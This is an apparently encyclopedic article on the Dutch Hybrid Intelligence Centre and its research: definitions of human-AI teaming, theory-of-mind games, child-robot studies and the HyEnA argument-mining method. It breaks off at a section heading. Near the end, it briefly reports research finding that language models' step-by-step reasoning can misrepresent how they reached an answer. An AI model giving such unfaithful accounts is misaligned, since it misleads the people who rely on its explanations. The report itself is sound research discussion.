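# The Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre and its research agenda for AI that augments people

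## The centre and what it means by hybrid intelligence

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a Dutch research programme on artificial intelligence (AI) that works together with people. It started in 2019, runs for ten years and brings together researchers in machine learning, psychology, social robotics, law and the ethics of technology. Its subject, hybrid intelligence (HI), is the combination of human and machine intelligence to reach goals that neither could reach alone. The programme favours augmentation, which helps people do a task better, over automation, in which a machine does the task instead. *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams* (Dell’Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the 1950s and the term to the late 1970s, when it appeared in writing on cybernetics and ergonomics.

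### The programme

The centre is funded by Gravitation, a Dutch Research Council (NWO) scheme for long-term, large-scale research. NWO made the award in August 2019, but sources differ slightly on the amount. Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* gives €19 million, and University of Groningen's *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence* (2019) gives "nearly" €20 million. Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched* gives €20 million over ten years and names the education ministry as the funder. All three figures work out to about €2 million a year.

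Six universities founded the Hybrid Intelligence Centre: Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, Delft University of Technology, and the universities of Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Its headquarters are on the VU campus. According to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*, Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021.

Frank van Harmelen, a professor at the VU who works on knowledge representation and reasoning, was the main applicant. He has been director since 2020, according to Ammodo's September 2023 interview *Frank van Harmelen*. In August 2026 the University of Twente still named him as the project's leader, and nobody appears to have succeeded him.

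When the work began, *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence* (van Harmelen, 2020) described plans for more than 50 PhD students and postdocs over ten years, alongside some 30 permanent staff. The first hiring round offered 27 positions. In 2023 van Harmelen told Ammodo that the centre had around eighty PhD students, well above the original plan. By December of that year the first group of PhD students had nearly finished and the centre was recruiting a second, according to the University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023). Another round followed in spring 2025. Neither NWO nor the centre seems to have published a midterm review, so outsiders have only the researchers' own account of the first half.

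### The definition and its rivals

The centre takes its definition of hybrid intelligence from its founding paper, *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020). The paper, whose 26 authors include van Harmelen, sets three conditions.

- The combination augments human intellect and capabilities instead of replacing them. A system that takes over someone's job fails here, however well it does the job.
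- It achieves goals that were "unreachable by either humans or machines alone".
- The interaction takes account of human expertise and intentions, together with ethical, legal and societal considerations.

The condition about unreachable goals is the most demanding, and the agenda does not apply it strictly. In one of its example applications, a scientist at a pharmaceutical company and a virtual assistant search databases and recent papers for work on a chemical compound, and find that others have already tested it without success. Akata and colleagues describe the gain as finishing the search in a day instead of weeks, but the scientist could have found this alone with more time. The examples better fit a looser reading, in which the team should do better than either the person or the machine alone, a result known as synergy. On either reading, a team that qualified in 2020 may not qualify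 later, because it stops qualifying once a machine can do the same work just as well without help.

The authors then divide the task of building such systems into four research questions, whose initials give the centre its acronym, CARE:

- Collaborative HI: how can developers build AI systems that work in synergy with people?
- Adaptive HI: how can these systems learn from, and adapt to, people and their surroundings?
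- Responsible HI: how can developers ensure that the systems behave ethically and responsibly?
- Explainable HI: how can AI systems and people share and explain their awareness, goals and strategies?

The four research themes correspond to weaknesses that the 2020 research agenda identified in machines. The agenda argued that machines already surpassed people in many pattern recognition and optimisation tasks but fell short on common sense, collaboration, adaptability, responsibility and explanation. People are good at these things. The whole agenda depends on this complementarity, in which each side can supply what the other lacks.

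The agenda also separates HI from human-in-the-loop machine learning, in which people label examples or correct outputs to improve a model. There, the person mostly helps the machine. Akata and colleagues want reciprocity, meaning that the machine should also model the person's skills, beliefs and goals and offer support where the person is weak, such as when they lose attention or look only for evidence that confirms a belief. They write that they are "aiming for" reciprocity, so it is a research goal more than a test that a given system can pass or fail.

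A rival definition had appeared a year earlier in business information systems. *Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) defines HI as the ability to achieve complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence, with better results than either could achieve alone, while both keep improving by learning from each other. "Better" is easier to satisfy than "unreachable". The learning requirement is harder, because an evaluator must show that the person and the machine have each improved over time, as well as measure what they achieve together. The definition does not mention replacement or ethics.

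AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that Dellermann and colleagues offer as an example, shows how far apart the two definitions are. It learned from the moves of human experts and reached a superhuman level. Professionals then took up ideas from its games, so people and machine did learn from each other. But AlphaGo needed no partner to play, and it is hard to see how it could count as HI under the agenda's definition, in which people and machines form teams with shared goals. Dellermann and colleagues also argued from a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work without human help, was still far off, so HI was the most likely division of labour for the coming decades. The Dutch agenda, by contrast, is mainly a choice about what researchers should build.

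### Does the term exclude anything?

Prakash and Mathewson (2020), in *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, thought the requirement of mutual learning was too narrow. Their example is Teachable Machine, a web tool that lets a user train a classifier by giving it inputs and checking the outputs. The user learns nothing new from teaching the classifier, so the tool would not count as hybrid intelligence under that requirement.

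Prakash and Mathewson define hybrid intelligence very broadly. Their definition covers any system that uses both human and machine intelligence at any point in its life cycle, from the first data collection to daily use. An ordinary classifier of cat pictures is therefore hybrid, because people gathered the pictures and debugged the model. The definition excludes only two kinds of system. One is human computation, in which people supply all the intelligence. Heteroglossia, for example, collects story ideas for writers from crowd workers through comments in Google Docs. The other is what Prakash and Mathewson call self-sufficient AI, which would need no human help in development or operation. They could not find a single case of it, and they conclude that all other AI systems are hybrid intelligence systems.

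Prakash and Mathewson's argument would make a centre for hybrid intelligence just a centre for AI, but it depends on the words "at any point", which have no equivalent in the Dutch definition. People helped make the cat classifier, but that does not mean it augments anyone or takes its users' intentions into account. Prakash and Mathewson also had a different purpose, which was to make developers think about people at every stage of their work. To tell hybrid systems apart, they proposed a spectrum based on how tightly human and machine are coupled and which of them dominates, but they did not define a unit of coupling.

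This reply does not fully answer the objection. The agenda does not say how to check whether a system meets its conditions, or meets them better than another system. Two systems could both be called hybrid intelligence and have little in common. Dell'Anna and colleagues, most of whom work at the centre's member universities, concede that the field lacks clarity about its central concept. They note that an earlier taxonomy by Dellermann's group lists Teachable Machine as an example of HI, a tool that Prakash and Mathewson thought the group's definition excluded.

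### A model of hybrid teams

They respond with a quality model, a software engineering term for a structured list of the characteristics that make a product good. They treat an HI system as a team and ask how good a team it is, which turns a yes-or-no question into a matter of degree.

They started from the Team Diagnostic Survey, an established questionnaire for finding the strengths and weaknesses of human teams. In May 2023, 50 HI researchers met to discuss whether the survey's 22 properties make sense for teams that include machines. To keep the discussion concrete, the organisers described four teams: people and robots in a warehouse, a viewer with a film recommender, a researcher with an AI assistant, and a shepherd with dogs. When the grant was announced, Catholijn Jonker of Delft and Leiden had earlier compared the AI that the project hoped to build to a dog that strengthens a shepherd's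 ability to herd sheep, Leiden University reported.

After the discussion, each participant was supposed to fill in one of three parts of the survey alone. Only 15 did, five for each part. For each property, at least three of the five respondents judged it important for HI, and all five did so for twelve properties. All five also found eight of these easy to apply to machines, including clear membership, interdependence, diversity and team norms. Respondents could not apply words such as "effort" and "reward" to software.

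On interdependence, one respondent said that people in the human–AI teams "can do their job without consulting the AI", while the AI could do nothing on its own. The shepherd and the dogs, by contrast, scored very high on interdependence. In the judgement of the field's own researchers, then, everyday examples of human–AI teams lacked the mutual need that the definition of HI presupposes.

From these answers Dell’Anna and colleagues derived seven attributes and refined them into sixteen.

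| Attribute | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Boundedness | Members know the team's structure and roles; members can identify each other |
| Interdependence | Members depend on each other; they rely on means of communication; they rely on means of coordination |
| Competency | The team's skills cover its tasks; members know each other's strengths and weaknesses |
| Purposefulness | The goal matters to the people involved; members know the goal and how tasks serve it |
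| Initiative | The team's structure lets members act independently; it lets them act unprompted |
| Normativity | Members know the team's norms; they reason about the norms and adjust their behaviour |
| Effectiveness | Users are satisfied with the work; the team gets better over time; members learn and are satisfied |

To test the model, they ran a competition three times in 2024: at AAMAS (a conference on software agents), at a conference in Malmö and at a meeting of the Dutch consortium. HI Comp (2024) sets out the rules of the Malmö round. Teams of two or three had about two hours and chose from four cases: drug research, a child with learning difficulties, a medical diagnosis and a cyberattack. Each team wrote one story in which collaboration went well because an attribute was present, and another in which it went badly because an attribute was missing. The organisers judged the stories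 on creativity, complexity, realism, potential impact and clarity, and gave €350 to the winners, Chiara Natali and Caterina Fregosi of the University of Milano-Bicocca. Natali has since become a postdoc on the Dutch project, where, according to VU Amsterdam, she works on frameworks and benchmarks for assessing HI systems.

Over the three rounds, 57 people in 24 teams wrote 48 stories. For each story, the writers rated from 1 to 5 how much each of the sixteen attributes had affected the outcome. In the stories that ended badly, mutual dependency scored highest, at 3.96 on average. The writers described people who relied on the AI without checking it. Knowledge of the team's structure and of members' strengths and weaknesses scored above 3.6 in both good and bad stories, because it let the team give each task to the right member. In the good stories, autonomy scored lowest, at 2.40. Participants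 mostly took it to mean the AI's autonomy and seldom considered how much freedom the team gave its human members, although the field aims to put people at the centre.

Dell'Anna and colleagues read the results as confirming that the attributes are relevant. The test was easy to pass, though, because participants received the list of attributes, had to build each story around at least one of them, and had to rate at least one 4 or 5. More than half called themselves very or extremely familiar with HI. Nobody observed a working team. Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are small and close to their own community, and they plan studies in which participants belong to the team being evaluated.

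The model only partly answers the breadth objection. Its vocabulary lets researchers clearly distinguish a cat classifier from a surgical team with an AI member, but it sets no threshold below which a system stops being HI, and so far it proposes measures only for effectiveness. It also omits synergy, the agenda's hardest condition. The model defines task performance as the satisfaction of the team's users, without comparing the result to what the person or the machine would have achieved alone. A team could therefore score well on all sixteen attributes and still do worse than its AI member working by itself. Researchers have to measure synergy separately, by experiment.

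### Influence

VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?* reports that other scientists had cited the agenda "hundreds of times" by the programme's halfway point. In it, van Harmelen credits the paper with part of the topic's momentum. He was more guarded with Ammodo in 2023, saying that good ideas often arise in several places at once and pointing to similar work in Germany and at Stanford, called human-centred AI.

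The centre's clearest influence on the field is the conference series Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI), which began in Amsterdam in 2022 and moved to Munich, then to Malmö in 2024 and Pisa in 2025. The fifth edition took place in Brussels from 6 to 10 July 2026. TU Delft's *Call for papers Hybrid Human Artificial Intelligence HHAI 2026* repeats the agenda's language almost word for word, including the goal of amplifying human intelligence instead of replacing it. VU Amsterdam's *Chiara, Giacomo and Tommaso at HHAI 2026* (2026) reports that Natali organised the third workshop on frictional design in Brussels, where one contribution covered interfaces that help scientists rely on language models only as much as they should.

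Kramer, Oey and colleagues (2026), in *Characterising HHAI as a Research Field*, reviewed the conference papers from 2022 to 2025. They found a mix of disciplines and of qualitative and quantitative methods, though computer science was still the main discipline. They suggested ways to involve other fields.

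## Making AI collaborate with people and adapt to them

Akata and colleagues want machines that act as partners, which is harder than making tools for people to operate. A partner has to keep track of what its teammates know, want and are about to do, so that it can help before anyone asks. It also needs some understanding of how teams divide work and of social norms such as returning a favour. It has to keep learning as it works, because teams, tasks and preferences change.

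### A microscope that does not adapt

Surgeons at Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam, use a digital microscope that is still a tool. The Modus V, made by the company Synaptive, has a robotic arm, recognises voice commands and tracks the surgeon's instruments. When the hospital bought it in 2020, the first of its kind in the Netherlands, the plastic surgeon Dalibor Vasilic called the possibilities "endless". By 2022 he had used it and was less happy: "It doesn't adapt to me, I have to adapt to it." Van Harmelen quotes both remarks in a slide presentation about the centre and lists the specific complaints that the microscope could not identify the surgeon's plan, predict the surgeon's next action or work out its own.

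Vasilic asked whether HI could help build something better, and the centre now works with the hospital's microsurgeons. A better version does not seem to exist yet. Around the programme's halfway point, VU Amsterdam wrote that the surgeons "want" to control the camera with AI that understands medical language, and neither the centre nor the hospital appears to have announced a finished system since. Better language understanding would solve only part of the problem, because the surgeon would still have to give commands. To move the camera at the right moment without a command, the microscope would have to predict the surgeon's next step.

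### Theory of mind in a small game

Researchers in Groningen, two of whom also co-wrote the agenda, studied how much such predictions help by having computer programs play games against each other. The programs differ in their theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and want. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) explain their method with rock–paper–scissors in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know*. A player who chooses at random can neither win nor lose in the long run. To win, a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's choices.

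An agent of order 0 looks only at the opponent's past moves. An agent of order 1 also considers that the opponent is trying to predict it, and an agent of order 2 considers that the opponent may be doing the same kind of reasoning about it. Suppose that both players have mostly played paper so far:

| Order | Reasoning | Predicts | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The opponent usually plays paper and will do so again. | Paper | Scissors |
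| 1 | The opponent has seen me play paper, expects more of it and will try to beat it. | Scissors | Rock |
| 2 | The opponent expects me to play scissors against its usual paper, and will try to beat that. | Rock | Paper |

An agent does not know in advance how sophisticated its opponent is, so an order-2 agent makes all three predictions and learns from experience which to trust. Its beliefs are probabilities. For example, it might give the opponent a 50% chance of playing rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. If a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, playing paper has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2. Based on these beliefs alone, the agent plays paper.

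Now suppose the agent's order-1 reasoning predicts that the opponent will play paper, and its confidence in this reasoning, *c*, is 0.9. The agent multiplies each of its original probabilities by 1 − *c* and then adds *c* to the probability of paper. This gives 5% rock, 93% paper and 2% scissors, so the agent switches to scissors.

After each round the agent sees what both players did and updates its numbers. How far they move depends on its learning speed, λ, which lies between 0 and 1:

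- **Beliefs.** The probability *b* of the move just played becomes (1 − λ)*b* + λ. The probability of every other move becomes (1 − λ)*b*.
- **Confidence.** If an order of reasoning predicted the opponent's move correctly, confidence in it becomes (1 − λ)*c* + λ. If the prediction was wrong, it becomes (1 − λ)*c*.

If the opponent does play paper and λ is 0.6, the agent's belief in paper rises from 0.3 to 0.72 and its confidence in order 1 rises from 0.9 to 0.96. The agent counts only the last round if λ is 1 and never learns if λ is 0.

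The agent updates its beliefs for orders 0 and 2 from the opponent's moves, but updates those for order 1 from its own moves, because they represent what the opponent expects it to do. Its confidence in order 2 does not rise if order 1 made the same correct prediction, which makes the agent less likely to overestimate its opponent.

### Where higher orders stop paying

de Weerd and colleagues let agents play against opponents exactly one order below them, in 500 series of 20 games for each combination of learning speeds. In rock–paper–scissors, order 1 beat order 0 on average whenever its learning speed was above 0.1, and won nearly every round when both sides learned fast. Order 2 beat order 1 by slightly less. Order 3 had only a small advantage over order 2, and sometimes lost to an opponent that learned slowly. Order 4 had no general advantage over order 3. The faster learner usually won.

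One possible reason is that rock–paper–scissors has only three moves, so a fourth prediction must repeat one of the first three. To test this, the researchers added a version with five moves in which each move still loses to exactly one other, but order 3 still gained little. The pattern also held in Limited Bidding, a game in which each player has tokens worth 1 to 5 and bids one per round, using each token once. There, order 3 averaged more than 0.1, out of a best possible score of 1, only against opponents that did not learn.

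The better explanation is that an order-2 opponent becomes hard to predict. Both players start with simple predictions and work up to order 2. At that point, all of the order-2 player's predictions about its order-3 opponent are wrong, so it loses confidence in them and drops back to order 0. When the order-3 player tries to exploit this, the order-2 player notices and returns to higher-order reasoning. Because the order-2 player keeps changing strategy, the order-3 player has nothing stable to predict with its extra layer of reasoning.

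In additional tests on simple games, agents seemed to gain more from remembering an opponent's past behaviour than from using theory of mind. In Limited Bidding, however, theory of mind gave benefits that memory did not.

### Does the evidence cover cooperation?

Every game in the 2013 paper is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, and no people took part. De Weerd and colleagues explicitly left cooperation and negotiation to future work. Akata and colleagues nonetheless cite the paper for the much broader claim that second-order theory of mind helps in competitive, cooperative and mixed-motive situations, and that agents with theory of mind can help people negotiate better outcomes. Van Harmelen repeats the claim in his slides, with the same citation.

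In *Negotiating with other minds*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) studied mixed motives with a trading game called Colored Trails. Two players move across a board of coloured tiles, and each must hand in a chip of the matching colour to step onto a tile. A player earns 100 points for each step towards a goal, 500 more for reaching it and 50 for every unused chip. Both can therefore gain from a trade, but each also wants to keep as many chips as possible. Neither knows the other's goal at the start, and they take turns making offers until they agree or one of them withdraws. First-order theory of mind helped only a little, but second-order theory of mind helped a great deal because it let agents reason about how to communicate their interests to their partner.

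The evidence that higher-order theory of mind helps in cooperation is weaker. In the same paper, de Weerd and colleagues cite their earlier simulation of a communication game, in which it helped agents reach a cooperative solution faster. They also cite a contrasting result from Devaine and colleagues, who simulated a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The population there settled at two-thirds order-2 agents and one-third order-1 agents, so more reasoning was not always better. Other models show that many forms of cooperation can arise from simple mechanisms without theory of mind.

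In the 2015 experiments, human players spontaneously used second-order reasoning when their computer partner was also capable of it. De Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge (2015) likewise argue in *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind* that software can bring out this reasoning in negotiators. Such agents are therefore promising training partners, though this does not by itself show that people go on to get better deals.

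So the agenda's claim is fair for competition and negotiation, but the evidence for cooperation is mixed, and the cited paper mostly doesn't support the claim. An operating theatre also differs from all of these games. In the games, the agents know the rules and the possible moves, and they can check every prediction a moment later. A surgeon's plan has many more possible next steps, and a wrong guess has worse consequences than losing a point.

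### Learning to cooperate in Space Cannons

The Groningen agents had a built-in theory of mind. Another approach is to let agents learn to cooperate by trial and error, with some human help. In *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, presented at the first HHAI conference in 2022, Verma and Acar tested this in Space Cannons, a video game they designed. Two agents each control a cannon and shoot at descending spaceships. Destroying a ship takes 160 hits, which is nearly impossible for one cannon.

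The scoring rewards equal effort. Each agent's contribution is its share of the hits on a ship, and the cooperation score, α, is 1 minus the difference between the two contributions. An agent receives α × its contribution × 20 points. If each agent lands half of the hits, both get 10 points. If they split the hits 75 to 25, α falls to 0.5 and they get 7.5 and 2.5, a total of 10 points instead of 20. An agent that destroys a ship by itself gets nothing.

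Verma and Acar trained the agents for 150 games in each of three ways and compared the average reward the two obtained.

| Training | What the agents learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human instruction | The game score, plus 1 point whenever a volunteer pressed a button to mark cooperation | Almost twice the baseline reward after 60 games of feedback |
| Imitation | Recordings of two people playing, mixed half and half with the agents' own experience | Modestly above the baseline |
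| Game score alone | The agents' own experience | Baseline |

Ten or twenty games of feedback through the button made no visible difference, and the benefit appeared only from thirty games on. The researchers also had to slow the game down so that the volunteer could keep up, and let the volunteer pause it to rest. Agents that learned only by imitating the recordings never learned to cooperate. Verma and Acar suggest that the recordings showed only expert play, so the agents had too little information about the other situations they got into.

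They call the imitation method inverse reinforcement learning, which normally means inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. Their agents did something simpler, replaying the recorded moves as extra experience without any model of the people they were copying.

The ranking is useful for anyone training software agents to work together, but it offers little evidence about working with people, because both teammates were programs and the humans were their trainers. This setup is close to the human-in-the-loop learning that Akata and colleagues want to go beyond in their agenda. They warn that results from teams of software agents may not carry over to mixed teams, since people react differently to the unexpected and will not always take orders from a machine.

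### Adaptation against safety and explanation

Akata and colleagues argue that a system in a changing team must adapt if it is to function at all. They add that a system that keeps changing is harder to keep safe, because it may learn something its developers would never have approved. Tests before release cover the system only as it was at that point. Developers can restrict what it learns by building limits into its reward, writing explicit rules, or controlling how it explores new behaviour, but each restriction also makes it less adaptive.

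Adaptation also makes a system's advice harder to explain. If a nurse asks in June why a system gave certain advice in March, its current state may no longer contain the answer. The system would need a record of how its data, settings and skills had changed, and a way to present that record to people with different backgrounds. The agenda poses this as an open research problem.

Two of the agenda's example scenarios would need this kind of adaptation. In a classroom, a small humanoid robot called Nao joins a remedial teacher and an educational therapist to help a child with learning difficulties. It combines their expertise with its own observations and suggests changes to the child's programme. In a hospital, a robot dog stays with a teenager who has leukaemia. It answers simple questions about diet or the day's schedule and passes medical ones to a suitable member of staff, taking into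 account who gets on well with the patient. It also remembers which terms it has already explained and tells the specialists about the patient's mood. Versions of both scenarios exist, but the agenda calls them preliminary.

### Robots that remember children

Both scenarios have a basic requirement that the child wants to keep talking to the robot, and this is where the centre's researchers have made the most progress. They began by studying first meetings. In a 2019 study of 75 children aged 8 to 11, Mike Ligthart of VU Amsterdam and colleagues tested five interaction patterns for getting acquainted, including open questions, closed questions and turn-taking planned in advance. Akata and colleagues report that some of the robot's behaviours worked substantially better than others, but don't give effect sizes.

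Children usually lose interest in a robot once the novelty wears off. In *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022) tested whether a robot could keep their interest by remembering them. Over two months, 46 schoolchildren aged 8 to 10 had five conversations of about 15 minutes with a robot called Hero, which was training for the Robot Olympics. From the second conversation on, Hero used what it had stored about each child, roughly once per minute. It mentioned the child's favourite animal, chose topics to match the child's interests, followed up on the child's earlier decisions in the story and repeated a secret handshake they had made up together. In the control condition, the conversations were just as long, but Hero used general remarks and a wave instead.

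The personalised robot held the children's interest for longer. They also felt closer to it, showed more positive social signals and experienced more continuity between the conversations. The robot ran on its own once a researcher had started it, which makes the result more relevant to real classrooms. Speech recognition was good enough for 82% of the robot's 2,094 questions, and for nearly all the rest the child could choose an answer by pressing a button on its foot.

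Hero largely avoids the conflict between adaptation and safety because very little about it changes. Professional writers helped prepare the dialogue, with gaps for a child's answers, and the software uses its stored history to choose among the prepared pieces. If Hero brings up pandas, a developer should be able to find out why. The researchers also kept to non-sensitive topics and switched the microphone on only to record an answer. But Hero can adapt only in ways that someone has prepared for, and a robot dog that judges a sick teenager's mood would need much more freedom.

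A longer study, *Back to School* (Ligthart, de Droog and colleagues, 2024), tested how well the approach works after a break. In it, 113 children practised maths with a robot tutor in four sessions, with nine months between the third and the fourth. Personalisation helped sustain the children's relationship with the robot, as long as they noticed when it referred to something they had told it. Choosing topics to suit each child did not make the children more interested in the material, probably because some of what the robot had stored was out of date or not socially relevant. A memory that is never updated is easy to check, but it becomes less accurate as children change.

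These studies show that a robot can keep a child's attention and goodwill over time, as a robot tutor or hospital companion would need to. They do not establish that the child learns more or copes better with illness, or that the robot provides something a teacher or nurse could not.

### Who should take the initiative?

An AI system that acts before anyone asks can also get in the way. Creative work is a good place to study this because people care whether the result is their own. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 papers from 2015 to 2023 on systems that contribute ideas to art, music, design or creative writing. Users who had a lot of control over the system were more satisfied, trusted it more and felt more strongly that the work was theirs. Systems that took the initiative could deepen the collaboration, but only when they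 adapted to the user and the situation.

Cobbie, a drawing robot, adds unexpected ideas to a sketch, but the user decides when and where it may draw. NOISA, a musical system, monitors how engaged a performer is and adds a quiet melody when engagement drops. Because NOISA acts without being asked, it depends much more than Cobbie on judging the performer's engagement correctly.

Most of these benefits concern how people felt about working with the system, not whether it led to better art. The review also left out programming and academic writing, where the goal is more fixed and a user might happily give up some control. Even in the arts, Singh and colleagues found few systems that help people define the problem at the start. They also found that users still struggle to adapt to AI tools, much as Vasilic did with the microscope.

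## Making AI responsible and able to explain itself

A system that acts on its own initiative can also cause unintended harm. Akata and colleagues therefore want HI systems to stay within ethical and legal limits and explain their actions to people. They divide responsibility between people, who reason about the ethics of a system while they design and regulate it, and the system itself, which would reason about norms and laws before acting.

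### Reasoning about the system

People have to settle who pays when an HI system causes damage. Akata and colleagues list several proposals: manufacturers could pay whether or not they were at fault, the burden of proof could shift to them, regulators could require certification, or a smart contract could compensate victims automatically. Lawyers and computer scientists also need to agree on their terms. A legal person need not be a moral agent, and an autonomous machine need not be self-conscious, so a court could hold a robot's maker liable without first deciding whether the robot understands right and wrong.

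Designers have to find out which values matter to the people a system affects, and then turn those values into requirements. The agenda identifies this second step as needing more research, because a programmer can't tell from a word like "privacy" what to build. The team behind Hero, the robot that talked with schoolchildren, turned privacy into a rule that the microphone would be on only to record an answer. That rule would not work for a robot dog that monitors a patient's mood, because the dog has to listen for much longer.

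### Reasoning by the system

Developers could translate a well-known moral theory into software, but someone would have to choose which one, and moral theories can conflict. Suppose a teenager in hospital tells a robot companion in confidence that they have been skipping meals. A system that maximises welfare would probably tell the doctor, while one that puts promises first might stay silent. Akata and colleagues leave open which ethics to program and whether machines can comprehend ethics.

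Alternatively, users could tell the system their own norms while it runs. This suits personal technology, where the right kind of support depends heavily on the situation. *Social AI for a Healthier Lifestyle* (Neerincx, van der Waa and colleagues, 2025) points out that the system then has to keep asking, because people understand the same value differently and their values change. Neerincx and colleagues also want software to determine when it needs consent, from whom and for what. Researchers have formal models of consent but have not yet built them fully into a health support system. Different users' norms may also conflict, and asking each user does not resolve the conflict.

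Legal reasoning by computer has had more practical success. Tax and benefits offices use programs that apply rules to very large numbers of cases, though a person still interprets the facts. For example, a program can calculate the benefit for a single parent, but an official may have to decide whether the applicant counts as single. The main obstacle is the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Specialists have to turn a law into rules before a program can apply it, and revise those rules when the law changes. In 2020 Akata and colleagues thought that deep learning on large collections of legal text might help, but expected this to be very difficult. Language models can now draft such rules, which probably shifts much of the work from writing them to checking them.

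### What makes a good explanation

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, so a good everyday explanation is contrastive. It is also selective, because people expect one or two causes and not the whole chain, although their biases affect which causes they pick. Finally, it is social, because the speaker fits it to what the listener seems to believe already, which takes some theory of mind.

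Neerincx and colleagues give the example of a lifestyle app that recommends walking instead of cycling because the client values family activities. The app adds that it would have recommended cycling if the client also valued friendly competition. This added sentence is a counterfactual, which describes a change in the input that would have changed the advice. The explanation leaves out most of the calculation and refers to something the client cares about. The client can also correct the app by telling it that they do enjoy competition.

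Users may be satisfied with an explanation that is false. According to Akata and colleagues, studies from the early 2000s found that people were much more satisfied with systems that justified their output. But much of the older research studied how people interacted with a system and how explanations could help, not whether the explanations were faithful, meaning that the stated reason actually produced the decision. Researchers can check this by changing the stated reason. For example, an app might rank walking above cycling and give as its reason that the client values family activities. If the client stops valuing them and the app still ranks walking higher, that value did not make the difference.

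The app's full message mixes the two aims. To motivate the client, it also mentions a walk they enjoyed with their grandchildren, describes how exercise helps the body use insulin and suggests starting with small steps. Neerincx and colleagues acknowledge that these additions do not explain how the AI works. The additions may well help someone start walking, but a client cannot easily tell which sentences in the message report the system's reasoning.

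Language models make this harder, because they can write a plausible reason for almost any answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 paper in which Turpin, Michael and colleagues found that a model's step-by-step reasoning can also misrepresent how it reached its answer.

### HyEnA: summarising what citizens think

Some of the centre's researchers have tested a hybrid method for telling a government what its citizens think without losing minority views, a task with ethical stakes. They compared the method with both software and people. In April and May 2020, 26,293 Dutch citizens gave their opinions on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. Three of the proposals drew 36,781 comments: letting young people meet in small groups, lifting all restrictions for immune people, and reopening hospitality and entertainment. *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining* (van der Meer,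 Liscio and colleagues, 2024) used these comments to test HyEnA (Hybrid Extraction of Arguments).

In the first step, five crowd workers per proposal read 51 comments each, or 765 across all three proposals. The software picked each worker's first comment at random. For each later one, it found the five comments least similar to what the worker had already read or written and showed the clearest of them. The worker decided whether the comment contained a new argument and, if so, wrote it down and marked it as for or against. For example, one worker read about a daughter who badly missed her friends and wrote "Positive for the psychological health of children". Workers skipped about half of the comments, mostly because they found no clear argument.

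The workers' lists overlapped, so the next step was to merge them. The software gave each pair of arguments two similarity scores, one based on the wording and one on the topics that people had assigned to them. It then arranged the pairs in sequences, from less to more similar on these scores, and asked people whether the two arguments in the middle pair made the same point. In a sequence of seven pairs, if people said that the fourth pair matched, the software counted the fifth, sixth and seventh as matches too. If they said it didn't, the software also ruled out the first three. People therefore had to judge about 60% fewer pairs. A clustering program then grouped the matching arguments.

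Finally, ChatGPT wrote one short argument for each group. Van der Meer and colleagues had also tried simpler methods, and on an automatic similarity measure, none did much better on average than picking an argument from the group at random. They chose ChatGPT mainly because its worst results were less bad.

Researchers compared HyEnA with an earlier analysis by six experts and with ArgKP, an automated program from 2020 that selects comments as candidate arguments and matches the other comments to them. Coverage is the share of comments that a method links to an argument. Precision is the share of those links that a majority of crowd workers judged correct, counting only comments that both methods had linked.

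| | HyEnA | ArgKP | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments read by people | 765 | None | About 3,000 (estimate) |
| Coverage of the same 765 comments | 0.34 | 0.16 | Not measured |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.56 | Not measured |

Using HyEnA, crowd workers read about a quarter as many comments as the experts did and found 25 of the experts' 30 arguments. They also found ten that the experts had missed, including one about young people's physical health. The five they missed included one about building herd immunity by reopening hospitality.

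The coverage result overstates HyEnA's performance, because its own software had chosen the 765 comments for their variety. When van der Meer and colleagues scored each method on everything it had processed, HyEnA was slightly ahead on two proposals and behind on the one about immune people. Most comments on that proposal opposed it, and many repeated the same arguments, which made them easy for ArgKP to match. Variety is still reasonable to measure if the aim is to protect minority views, because a method that handles only the common arguments well would give policymakers a poor picture of the rest.

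HyEnA clearly saved expert reading time, but the comparison does not show that it took less human work overall. Besides the 15 people who read comments, 20 assigned topics and 243 compared arguments. The 243 judged 3,302 pairs, with three people per pair, making nearly 10,000 judgements. People also often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would give, they scored 0.34 when comparing arguments and 0.36 when checking the links on which precision depends.

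HyEnA's results are easier to explain because a policymaker can trace each final argument back to the comments it came from. ChatGPT's rewriting weakens that link a little. Precision was 0.789 with the workers' wording and 0.765 with ChatGPT's, perhaps because a summary of a group is more general than any single comment.

More importantly, van der Meer and colleagues did not test a language model doing the whole task alone. They expected one to do better than ArgKP, but worried that it might invent arguments or misrepresent marginalised groups. Language models have improved greatly since then, so HyEnA's lead over a program from 2020 is weak evidence that the hybrid method would outperform a current model. Some workers also reported more sympathy for the views they had read, a benefit that would be lost if a model did all the reading.

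Overlapping teams also study the values behind arguments, since two people can support the same policy for different reasons. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), which the centre partly funded, is about identifying value-laden arguments that people will interpret differently. HyEnA settles such disagreements by majority vote, which would be a questionable choice for values because the minority may have read the argument in another reasonable way.

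### A diabetes coach

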